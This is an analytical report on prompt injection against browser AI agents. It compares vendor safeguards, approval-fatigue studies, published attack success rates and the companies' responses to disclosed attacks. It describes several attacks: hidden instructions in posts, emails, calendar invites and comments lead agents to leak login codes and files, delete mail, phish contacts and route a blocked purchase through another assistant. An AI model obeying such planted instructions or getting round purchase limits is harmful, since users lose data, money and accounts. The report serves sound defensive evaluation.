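ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it shares personal information, makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that before sharing sensitive information, ChatGPT explains what it will send, where and why. This explanation gives the user more information than a bare request for permission, but if a web page has deceived the model that writes it, the stated reason could come from the attacker.

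Chrome uses ordinary software to check sites against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites, and asks the user before the agent opens a site on the list. Parker says Chrome also asks before signing in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent only tries to pause.

Anthropic blocks Claude from adult sites and known piracy sites, and Claude asks before opening financial ones. The company concedes that it has probably missed some sites in these categories. The blocks do little to protect someone whose agent reads an email containing a prompt injection, since webmail is in neither blocked category. Organisations can also restrict Claude to approved sites. Individuals start with less strict settings than organisations that handle health data under the US privacy law HIPAA. In those organisations, the extension is off by default, and after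 an owner turns it on, it can't open a site until the owner allows it.

Both companies also advise users to give specific instructions. OpenAI warned against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. It is also easier to check automatically whether the agent's actions fit a narrow request. Sending a file to a stranger doesn't fit "list tomorrow's meetings", but it might fit "deal with my inbox". However, giving specific instructions requires users to do more of the thinking they hoped to delegate.

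| Protection | Default | Who can change it | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of new sites, ChatGPT desktop app and cloud browser | On | User | A prompt for each new site |
| Approval of each step, Claude in Chrome's Cowork panel | Off, with automatic screening instead | User | Frequent interruptions |
| Confirmation before sensitive sites, Chrome | On | Google sets the list | A prompt at banks and medical sites |
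| Separation from the user's log-ins, ChatGPT cloud browser | On until the user signs in | User | Signing in again and clearing data afterwards |
| Separate browser profile, Claude in Chrome | Off | User | Setting it up and switching between profiles |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages, ChatGPT | On | OpenAI sets the list of actions | A prompt each time |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages, Chrome | On, but the agent only tries to pause | Google sets the checks | A prompt, or a last step by hand |
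| Ban on purchases, Claude in Chrome | On | Anthropic | The user pays by hand |
| Blocked site categories, Claude in Chrome | On | Anthropic; administrators can add sites | Little for most people |
| Narrow instructions, all agents | None | User | More planning for each task |
| Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT | Off | User or administrator | No live browsing |

### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

In February, OpenAI announced "Elevated Risk" labels for a short list of features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. Its help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, gives network access for Codex as an example but doesn't list every labeled feature.

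Codex's documentation describes two more decisions left to the user. One is whether to turn on "always allow browser content", which stops Codex from asking before it uses a website. The other is whether to give Codex access to the user's browser history, which may contain search terms and the addresses of a company's internal pages. OpenAI warns that a misleading page can make Codex more likely to copy this data somewhere unintended. Codex asks each time it needs the history, and users cannot approve these requests in advance.

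OpenAI usually puts guidance on a feature's particular risk beside its warning label. It tells users that prompt injection is the most common risk, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. The help page also states that OpenAI's standard representations and warranties don't cover labelled features.

OpenAI has weakened its promise to remove a label once it judges the risk low enough. It wrote "will remove" in February but "may remove" on its help page by September. That page listed no feature that had lost its label. Any labels inside Atlas disappeared with the browser, but that isn't evidence that the risk fell. Without a complete list of labeled features from February, an outsider would have trouble noticing a removal.

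### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation protects users only if they read it. Anthropic tested this before changing the default in Claude Code. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

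Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used the study to justify a change it wanted to make, and the conditions probably exaggerated people's carelessness, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did worse as the prompts accumulated, which is what one would expect from fatigue.

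In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off, and many users have told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Outside researchers have found similar behaviour. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, and people may not describe their own habits accurately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, reports that practitioners described giving up on reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. The paper warns that repeated approval may not signal growing trust, which matters if a product uses past approvals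 to decide what to allow next.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

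Most of this evidence comes from coding and may not carry over fully to browsers. "Send this message to this address?" is easier to understand than a line of code, and an agent that asks only before purchases and messages will ask less often. In Claude Code's own figures, users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them, which gives some reason for optimism.

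In the manual mode of Anthropic's older side panel for Chrome, Claude first presented a plan that named the sites it would visit and that the user could change. The newer Cowork panel skips the plan and, in manual mode, asks about each action, which is closer to the kind of request that people approve without much thought.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of those misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic calls automatic mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The new default is therefore probably an improvement for most people but worse for the few who review that carefully, unless they change it back.

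Users also still see some approval prompts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude in Chrome does much the same after repeated blocks. During a persistent attack, the decision may therefore return to a user who has stopped watching.

### The dispute over responsibility

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams, because training users can't repair a flaw in the model. On this view, OpenAI is treating a defect in its product as an ordinary hazard of the internet. The Decoder concluded that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until the defect is fixed.

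Willison went further in August 2025, writing that he had trouble imagining how releasing browser agents without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. Attack success rates have fallen since then, but his argument doesn't depend on a particular rate. He expects someone to get through if layers of defence make an attack harder but still possible, because attackers can keep trying. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk, and the studies of approval, including Anthropic's, support him on this.

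The companies can reasonably answer that no single safeguard has to be perfect if an attack must get past several. OpenAI also argues that people should be able to decide for themselves whether to accept the remaining risk. Someone who uses a logged-out agent to compare prices on public sites has little to lose. Banning agents until protection is complete would deny that person a useful tool because of dangers that mainly affect other people. Willison himself acknowledges that the demand is significant. Anthropic can add that many people already switch off permission prompts, so a product with automatic screening may be safer than what they would otherwise use.

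I find the argument that users can choose to accept the risk convincing when an agent is comparing prices, but much less so when it is working in someone's inbox. Users can't tell from a warning label how likely harm is, and the people who wrote to that inbox haven't chosen to take the risk. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome on sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every mailbox, including the one in Anthropic's own example of Claude drafting replies to meeting requests.

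Anthropic also tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" Claude takes, whatever the legal effect of that statement. When the automatic check allows an action, the user hasn't made that decision, and Anthropic defends the new default by arguing that most users would have decided badly.

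## How to read published attack success rates

How much a user can safely leave to an agent depends on how often attacks on it succeed. Companies that report this usually give an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed in a test. Anthropic's published rates for its browser agent make the problem look nearly solved: 11.2% in August 2025, 1.4% that November, and less than 0.08% on a help page in 2026.

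Claude has become harder to hijack, but these three numbers don't measure by how much, because they don't come from the same test. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 ran Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the 1.4% rate, on a newer test with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time.

### Anthropic's browser tests

For the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, Claude deleted the user's emails after an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed no further confirmation was necessary. All the tests used an experimental autonomous mode, so the rates don't account for users who would read a request and refuse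 it.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. On this small "challenge" set, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to zero. If Anthropic had reported only this set, it could have announced a rate of zero instead of 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate".

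In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts at each simulated web environment in which Claude had a task to do. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded, compared with 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so there were probably only a few dozen environments, and 1.4% means roughly 30 to 45 successful attacks.

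Newer models then came close to a perfect score on Anthropic's automated browser test. To build a harder test, the company had professional red-teamers look for new attacks in more complex web environments, and it kept 129 of these environments out of the training of the models it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, gives attack success rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. Without extended thinking, the rates were 17.8% and zero.

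Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, again reports results from 129 environments. Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, the agent behind the extension's newer side panel. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. None succeeded in auto mode, which screens incoming content and checks each action.

When the extension became generally available in August, Anthropic reported that, with both layers running, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and described them all as low in severity.

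| Published | Model | Attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in the pilot | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% in auto mode |
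| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% in auto mode |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% with the safeguards of November 2025 |

### Why 1.4% became 16.7%

The change in attacks is the most likely reason for the twelvefold difference in Opus 4.5's results, though other things changed too. The August 2026 run used extended thinking, unlike the November run. Anthropic also replaced the model that graded the results because the old one was no longer available, but it says the new grading produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the attack success rate.

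The safeguards held up worse than the model against the red-teamers' attacks. They had cut the success rate of the 2025 attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, but they cut the red-teamers' success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Customers who installed the extension in December 2025 because of the 1.4% figure had a product that a more skilled attacker might have got through about once in six attempts.

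A fair comparison uses the same test for both models. On the newer test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. With each model's best safeguards, it fell from 16.7% to zero.

Newer models are not always more robust. Without safeguards, 5.9% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview in the May card, and 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5 in the July card. Anthropic also acknowledged in May that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including coding and controlling a computer through its screen, although it did better in the browser. On its help page, Anthropic tells users that Opus 4.8 is significantly more robust than previous models. That is true of the browser test compared with Opus 4.7, but too broad as a general claim.

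### What a zero means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the zero result as a possible breakthrough, while pointing out that it held only with auto mode on. It also holds only for the attacks in the test. The red-teamers had developed the attacks in the May card against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned that they might miss weaknesses specific to other models. Opus 4.8's rate without safeguards was 31.5% in both the May and July cards, which suggests that the July test reused those attacks. If so, attacks designed to beat an older model failed against a newer one with more protection. A buyer can't infer from that what the same red-teamers could do with a few weeks to work on Opus 5 in auto mode.

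Anthropic's attackers had some advantages over real ones. Anthropic notes that a real attacker risks detection with every new attempt and usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent.

The sample is also small. Suppose the 129 environments were a random draw from all the situations an attacker might exploit, and that a share *p* of those situations could be breached within ten attempts. The probability of seeing no breach in the test would be (1 − *p*)^129. That probability stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 2.3%, so a result of zero is compatible with roughly one situation in 43 being vulnerable. The true figure is even more uncertain because the environments were not a random draw.

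Anthropic treats an attack success rate of zero as a sign that a test has stopped being useful. It retired its original browser test after no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. For coding, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The standard version found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against earlier Claude models, and it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

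### Where the help page's 0.08% comes from

Anthropic has published attack success rates of both 0.5% and "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. The two figures probably describe different safeguards. The 0.5% is from the May card and covers the safeguards Anthropic used then. In the July card, Anthropic gives 0.08% for the same model in auto mode, which adds the check on each action. Ten attempts in each of 129 environments makes 1,290 attempts, and one success in 1,290 is 0.078%, which would explain the 0.08% threshold on the help page.

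With numbers this small, chance can affect the results. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.8 had no failures in May and one in July, although the July safeguards should have been stronger.

The help page's description of the test doesn't fit this explanation. Anthropic attributes the figure to "internal testing that combines known effective attack techniques", which sounds like the automated attacker of November 2025, not the red-teamers' attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was also close to zero on the earlier automated test, so the figure could have come from either test. The difference matters because Anthropic has retired the automated test as too easy.

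If the figure comes from the July card, it also depends on the automatic check of actions being on. Users who switch to approving actions themselves still have incoming content screened, but their own judgement replaces the automatic check, and no attack success rate measures that judgement. The figure is also for only one model, and the 0.3% for Fable 5 is nearly four times as high.

### A hundred attempts at the same target

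An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 attempts, an attacker would have about a 76% chance of getting through if *p* is 1.4%, and about an 8% chance if *p* is 0.08%.

Attempts are not independent in practice. A model that resists one disguised order to forward an email is likely to resist a slightly reworded one, while in some tasks almost any attack works. Suppose a test makes 100 attempts in each of 500 environments, and 1.4% of the 50,000 attempts succeed. Those 700 successes could all come from seven environments where every attempt works, which is 1.4% of the environments, or they could be spread across all 500, so that the attacker breaches every one. Anthropic's figure of 1.4% from November 2025 fits either case,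 or anything in between.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark that show how far repeated attempts depart from independence. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate of at least one success was 33.6% within ten attempts, close to the 38% that independence would predict, and 63% within 100 attempts, well below the predicted 99%. The formula therefore overstates the risk here, but repeated attempts still raised the attacker's success rate from 4.7% to 63%.

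Anthropic's 2026 system cards report attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario, and the choice between them can change which model looks safer. In the May coding test without safeguards, 2.34% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.7 looks three times as robust. But after 200 attempts, the attacker had breached 60% of the scenarios with Opus 4.7 and 57.5% with Opus 4.8, so by that measure Opus 4.8 looks slightly safer.

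The July browser test has a similar pair of results. Opus 5's attack success rate was four times Sonnet 5's (3.7% against 0.93%), but attackers breached almost as many environments with Sonnet 5 (nine) as with Opus 5 (eleven). Opus 5's roughly 48 failures were concentrated in a few environments, while Sonnet 5's 12 were scattered.

Which count matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who posts one malicious comment for thousands of agents to read will succeed at about the per-attempt rate. For a company worried about a rival that keeps emailing its finance director, the share of scenarios breached matters more.

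### A rate for one product

The same model can resist prompt injection well in one product and poorly in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the results in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

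Opus 5's results are much more even, but it had a perfect score only in the browser. With content screening on, Anthropic recorded at least one successful attack in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and in 1 of 14 scenarios where the model controlled a computer through its screen. Comparing these results with the browser score is a little unfair, because the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in these tests, compared with ten in the browser, and these tests didn't include the check on actions.

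Outside researchers may also find weaknesses that a company's tests don't cover. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the figures for the browser extension, since Claude Code is a different product, but someone who uses both needs the figures for each.

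### What the other companies publish

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had published tests of Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use: tools, coding, computer control and the browser. OpenAI had published one test of GPT-5.5, which ran known attacks against connectors (the links through which ChatGPT reads other services) and produced a single score. VentureBeat found no injection test in Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark for its open Llama models. Only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts.

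OpenAI has since narrowed the gap by publishing the GPT-Red paper, and Google by publishing its study of agent swarms. The Google study gives success rates for up to 320 attempts and for attackers of different strengths, which is more than Anthropic provides for its browser test. But both papers mainly describe models without the safeguards around them, so a buyer can't learn from them how often an attack would succeed against the browser agent in ChatGPT or Chrome.

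VentureBeat's comparison did not cover Perplexity or Microsoft. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no documented safety results for Perplexity's Comet, so the best available numbers come from outsiders, such as the cross-site leak test by Wang and colleagues. That test covered one kind of harm and used handwritten attacks, so its results aren't comparable to Anthropic's 0.3%. For Microsoft, a rate is useful only if it's clear which Copilot it describes.

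Even Anthropic's figures leave out information buyers need. Anthropic defended Opus 4.8's slightly weaker coding result with safeguards on as a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. But it gave no false positive rate alongside that result, so readers can't judge the trade-off.

All these rates also measure only how often attacks succeed once they have arrived. A user's actual risk depends as well on how many attacks they encounter, which no test can measure. That number may still be low for most people, as OpenAI said it was in November 2025. But a low success rate is less reassuring if attacks become common, and criminals have more reason to write them as more people use agents.

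### Benchmarks that cover several companies

A buyer choosing between products would like one test for all of them. The closest thing is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the company built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Participants in a competition tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money, in 28 scenarios. From their attacks, Anthropic selected 1,130 that tended to work on more than one model. The results in the Opus 5 card show how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

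| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The gap between Claude and the other models is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference. Anthropic reports that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5. OpenAI reports a similar figure for Sol, with fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts succeeding, though the attacks were different. In the card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes it as the company's most robust yet on this benchmark.

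The exact ranking warrants caution. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. If they did, the competitors' models had an advantage. Anthropic also warns that results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable, because participants developed the attacks directly against that model. A model tends to look worse than others on attacks developed against it. Outsiders helped build the benchmark, but Anthropic selected the attacks and published these results in a document that accompanied a product launch.

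The benchmark also replaced an older one from Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming, that had become too easy for Claude. On the older benchmark's 19 scenarios, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 9.6% of the time. The Opus 5 card no longer reports it.

A live competition avoids some of the problems of a fixed set. In the spring of 2026, Gray Swan and Anthropic ran a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers attacked models from several companies for prize money. The organisers hid the models' identities so the red-teamers couldn't concentrate on a particular company. Four of the 12 scenarios were in a browser. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 came between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 and ahead of all comparable models from other companies. Anthropic planned another contest for Opus 5 but was still setting it up when it released the model.

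Security companies also publish benchmarks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models from several providers on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, using attacks modelled on ones the company has seen in its research. PromptArmor advertises its high success rates and says its benchmark is the only one known to have breached Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its incentive is the opposite of a developer's, because it sells protection from attacks and benefits when they work. The benchmark is therefore a useful check on developers' numbers, but buyers should ask the same questions about its method as about Anthropic's.

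Nearly all of these benchmarks compare models rather than the products customers buy. A browser agent with a weaker model and strict limits on what it can reach might be safer than one with a better model and access to every open account, but none of the rankings would show this.

### Questions for a published rate

Five questions cover most of what can make a rate misleading.

- **Does it count attempts or targets?** In the May browser test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards succeeded in 23.6% of attempts but in 46.5% of environments. A company could truthfully have published either. If it gives a rate per target, it also has to give the number of attempts.
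- **Did the attacker adapt, and to what?** An attack that someone refined against last year's model is a fixed attack as far as this year's is concerned. The strongest evidence comes from attackers who worked on the current model with its current safeguards.
- **Were the safeguards on?** They cut Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when it controlled a computer through its screen. A buyer needs the rate with safeguards to judge the product and the rate without them to see how much depends on the safeguards working.
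- **Which product and setting does it describe?** Anthropic's zero for Opus 5 is for Cowork's browser use in auto mode.
- **Who ran the test, and who decided to publish it?** Anthropic designed, ran and graded its browser test, and outsiders can't repeat it without the 129 environments. Its record of publishing bad results, such as the 16.7% for Opus 4.5, is a reason to trust the numbers more than one would trust a company that publishes only good ones. An independent test of the extension as customers use it would be better evidence.

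## How companies respond when outsiders report an attack

Outsiders have been testing these products since the summer of 2025, mostly by finding an attack that works and reporting it to the company. Their reports give the public a rare chance to compare what a company says with what it does. When OpenAI launched Atlas, for example, its security chief said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns, according to Fortune. Nobody outside OpenAI can watch those systems handle a live attack, but researchers usually publish when they reported a flaw, how the company replied and whether the attack still works.

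Most of these researchers have something to sell. Brave makes a browser that competes with the ones it tests. Zenity, which produced several of the findings below, sells protection for AI agents, and the security conference LABScon introduces Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, as someone who "helps enterprises secure AI agents". Aim Security, Tenable, LayerX and Manifold are also security companies. The exception is a team at the University of Washington, though gifts from Microsoft paid for part of its work. Researchers with a product to sell may exaggerate, so it matters whether the AI company confirmed the flaw or someone else repeated the attack.

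### Perplexity's repairs to Comet

On 25 July 2025, Brave told Perplexity that Perplexity's Comet browser would follow instructions hidden in a Reddit post. Futurism's *Agent Grift* reports that pointing Comet at the post was enough to trigger the attack. In Brave's demonstration, when a user asked for a summary, Comet fetched a login code from the user's Gmail and posted it where the attacker could read it, so the user could lose their Perplexity account.

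According to Brave, Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, so Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested again, found that this kind of attack still worked, and reported it a second time. Perplexity told the press that it had fixed the flaw, which may still have been true of the attack Brave first reported.

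On 22 October 2025 Zenity reported to Perplexity that a calendar invitation could make its Comet browser leak files from the user's computer. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. Perplexity reproduced the attack, rated it critical, and changed the browser's code so that the agent could no longer open local files.

That repair also needed a second attempt. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Zenity got around the block on 27 January 2026, Perplexity patched it again on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that the attack had stopped working. The whole process took 114 days, which is slow for a flaw Perplexity itself called critical, but it left customers with a rule in ordinary software that Zenity had tested twice. The Decoder reported that Zenity praised Perplexity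 for treating its own agent as untrusted.

The same research showed that an attacker could steal credentials from the password manager 1Password through Comet. 1Password responded by adding options, including one to disable automatic sign-in, and Perplexity lets users block the agent from sensitive sites. Some of these protections work only if the user sets them up.

### Microsoft and EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Security reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it later named EchoLeak. One email could make Copilot send out confidential material from the recipient's organisation without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. When Aim published the attack in June, Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

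Five months is a long time to leave such a flaw open in a product that reads a company's mail. But Microsoft accepted that an injected instruction could expose a vulnerability in its product, which some companies have not done.

### OpenAI, Tenable and Zenity

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques that could be combined to leak private information from a ChatGPT user's saved memories and past chats. In one demonstration, the victim only asked a question that led ChatGPT to search the web. In another, the attack saved a false memory so that ChatGPT would keep leaking data in later conversations.

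Three of the seven findings are ways for an attacker's instructions to reach the model, and most of the others make an injection more useful to the attacker once it has arrived, for instance by hiding it from the user. Some are much easier to repair than others. One relied on an error in how the ChatGPT website displayed text, which a programmer can correct. Another, which is harder to repair, relied on ChatGPT following instructions that had entered the conversation through a separate browsing model. OpenAI had kept that model away from the user's memories as a precaution, but ChatGPT still received its answers.

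OpenAI worked with Tenable and fixed some of the flaws. Tenable had done most of its research on the older GPT-4o, but it confirmed that several of its attacks still worked on GPT-5. It did not publish a list of which flaws had been fixed and when, so ChatGPT users could not tell which of the seven remained.

On 11 January 2026, Zenity reported two attacks on Atlas to OpenAI. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* explains that both began with a comment planted under a post on X and an ordinary request from the user, such as to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. In the first attack, Atlas sent a phishing message to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. In the second, it filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

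Zenity's researchers spent a couple of days trying to make Atlas press the final purchase button, but it never did. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. OpenAI's rule kept Atlas from pressing the button but didn't cover every way of buying something, much as Lockdown Mode had covered live browsing but not the preview window.

OpenAI had enforced the purchase limit in code, but it had only instructed the model to get the user's confirmation before sending a message, and the attack overcame that instruction. A customer reading that Atlas asked before purchases and messages could not have known that the purchase confirmation was so much stronger.

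Despite these results, Zenity Labs called Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". The two attacks were part of a larger study that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reported that the study found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Atlas received most of the publicity, although the article said other browser agents were reportedly easier to compromise.

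OpenAI took 37 days to acknowledge the report. It wrote on 17 February that there were "meaningful risks" and that resistance to prompt injection was an active area of work. In August it told the press that it had strengthened Atlas with updates earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in the ChatGPT app. Zenity says there is no patch. These statements can both be true, because an update can make an attack fail more often without ruling it out. But Zenity's timeline lists no retest, and OpenAI shut Atlas down within days of the presentation. Trying both attacks on the ChatGPT app would now be a useful experiment.

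### Anthropic's "informative" reports

Zenity's attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension did more damage than either attack on Atlas. The victim asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which came from the attacker. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how the attacker could then copy the inbox and take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts, while the victim still got the summary. In another version, the attacker gained access to every file in the victim's Google Drive, but the victim first had to approve a plan that included Drive.

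Zenity reported the problem on 27 December 2025 and sent a second report, about the account takeovers, on 12 January. HackerOne, which receives such reports for Anthropic, closed the second as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January Anthropic closed the first as "Informative", HackerOne's label for useful reports that need no immediate action, and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the risks persisted. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched.

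That same January, Anthropic fixed a more conventional flaw in the extension. BeyondMachines reported that versions before 1.0.41, which was released on 15 January, could let an attacker read private documents and send emails as the user. The harm was similar to what Zenity had demonstrated, but the cause included outdated code from another company that Anthropic's site relied on, and Anthropic could replace that code.

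A third group of reports concerned malicious extensions that give Claude orders from inside the same browser. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, LayerX reported this problem, which it called ClaudeBleed, on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic released a patch on 6 May. On 21 May Manifold reported two further flaws. It found that another extension could forge a user's click and start one of nine tasks built into Claude's extension, some of which read the user's email and documents.

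Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports the next day and then closed both. It closed the one about forged clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said ClaudeBleed "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other report as informative, arguing that the setting involved was used only for tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reported that the vulnerable code was unchanged eight updates later, in the 7 July version.

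The attacker must get the victim to install a malicious extension, which is harder than sending an email. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Manifold rated the forged click as high severity, or critical for users who have let Claude act without asking. The attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the flaw was in the code of Claude's extension. Anthropic's published success rates measure how well Claude resists hostile web content, so they would probably not have revealed the flaw.

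Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August, seven weeks after the version that Manifold had rechecked. Anthropic had said it would fix some vulnerabilities before that release but never listed them, so nobody can show that this commitment covered ClaudeBleed or Zenity's attack.

### One attack on six products

LayerX made a more direct comparison in June 2026 by trying one attack on six browsers and extensions, with a harmless text file standing in for a user's login credentials. All six copied the mock credentials and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a breach of its rules, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026).

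The companies' responses differed far more than their products had. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not reply. This is LayerX's account, and one successful demonstration per product doesn't show how often the attack works. Still, OpenAI's response was the best in this comparison, as it was in Zenity's, and Perplexity's was much worse than its response to the leak of local files.

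### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) instead assumed that some prompt injections would succeed and examined what a hijacked agent could then reach. In late January and early February 2026, they used websites they had built to test seven products by hand: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas (with and without its agent mode), Gemini in Chrome, Claude's Chrome extension, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Comet.

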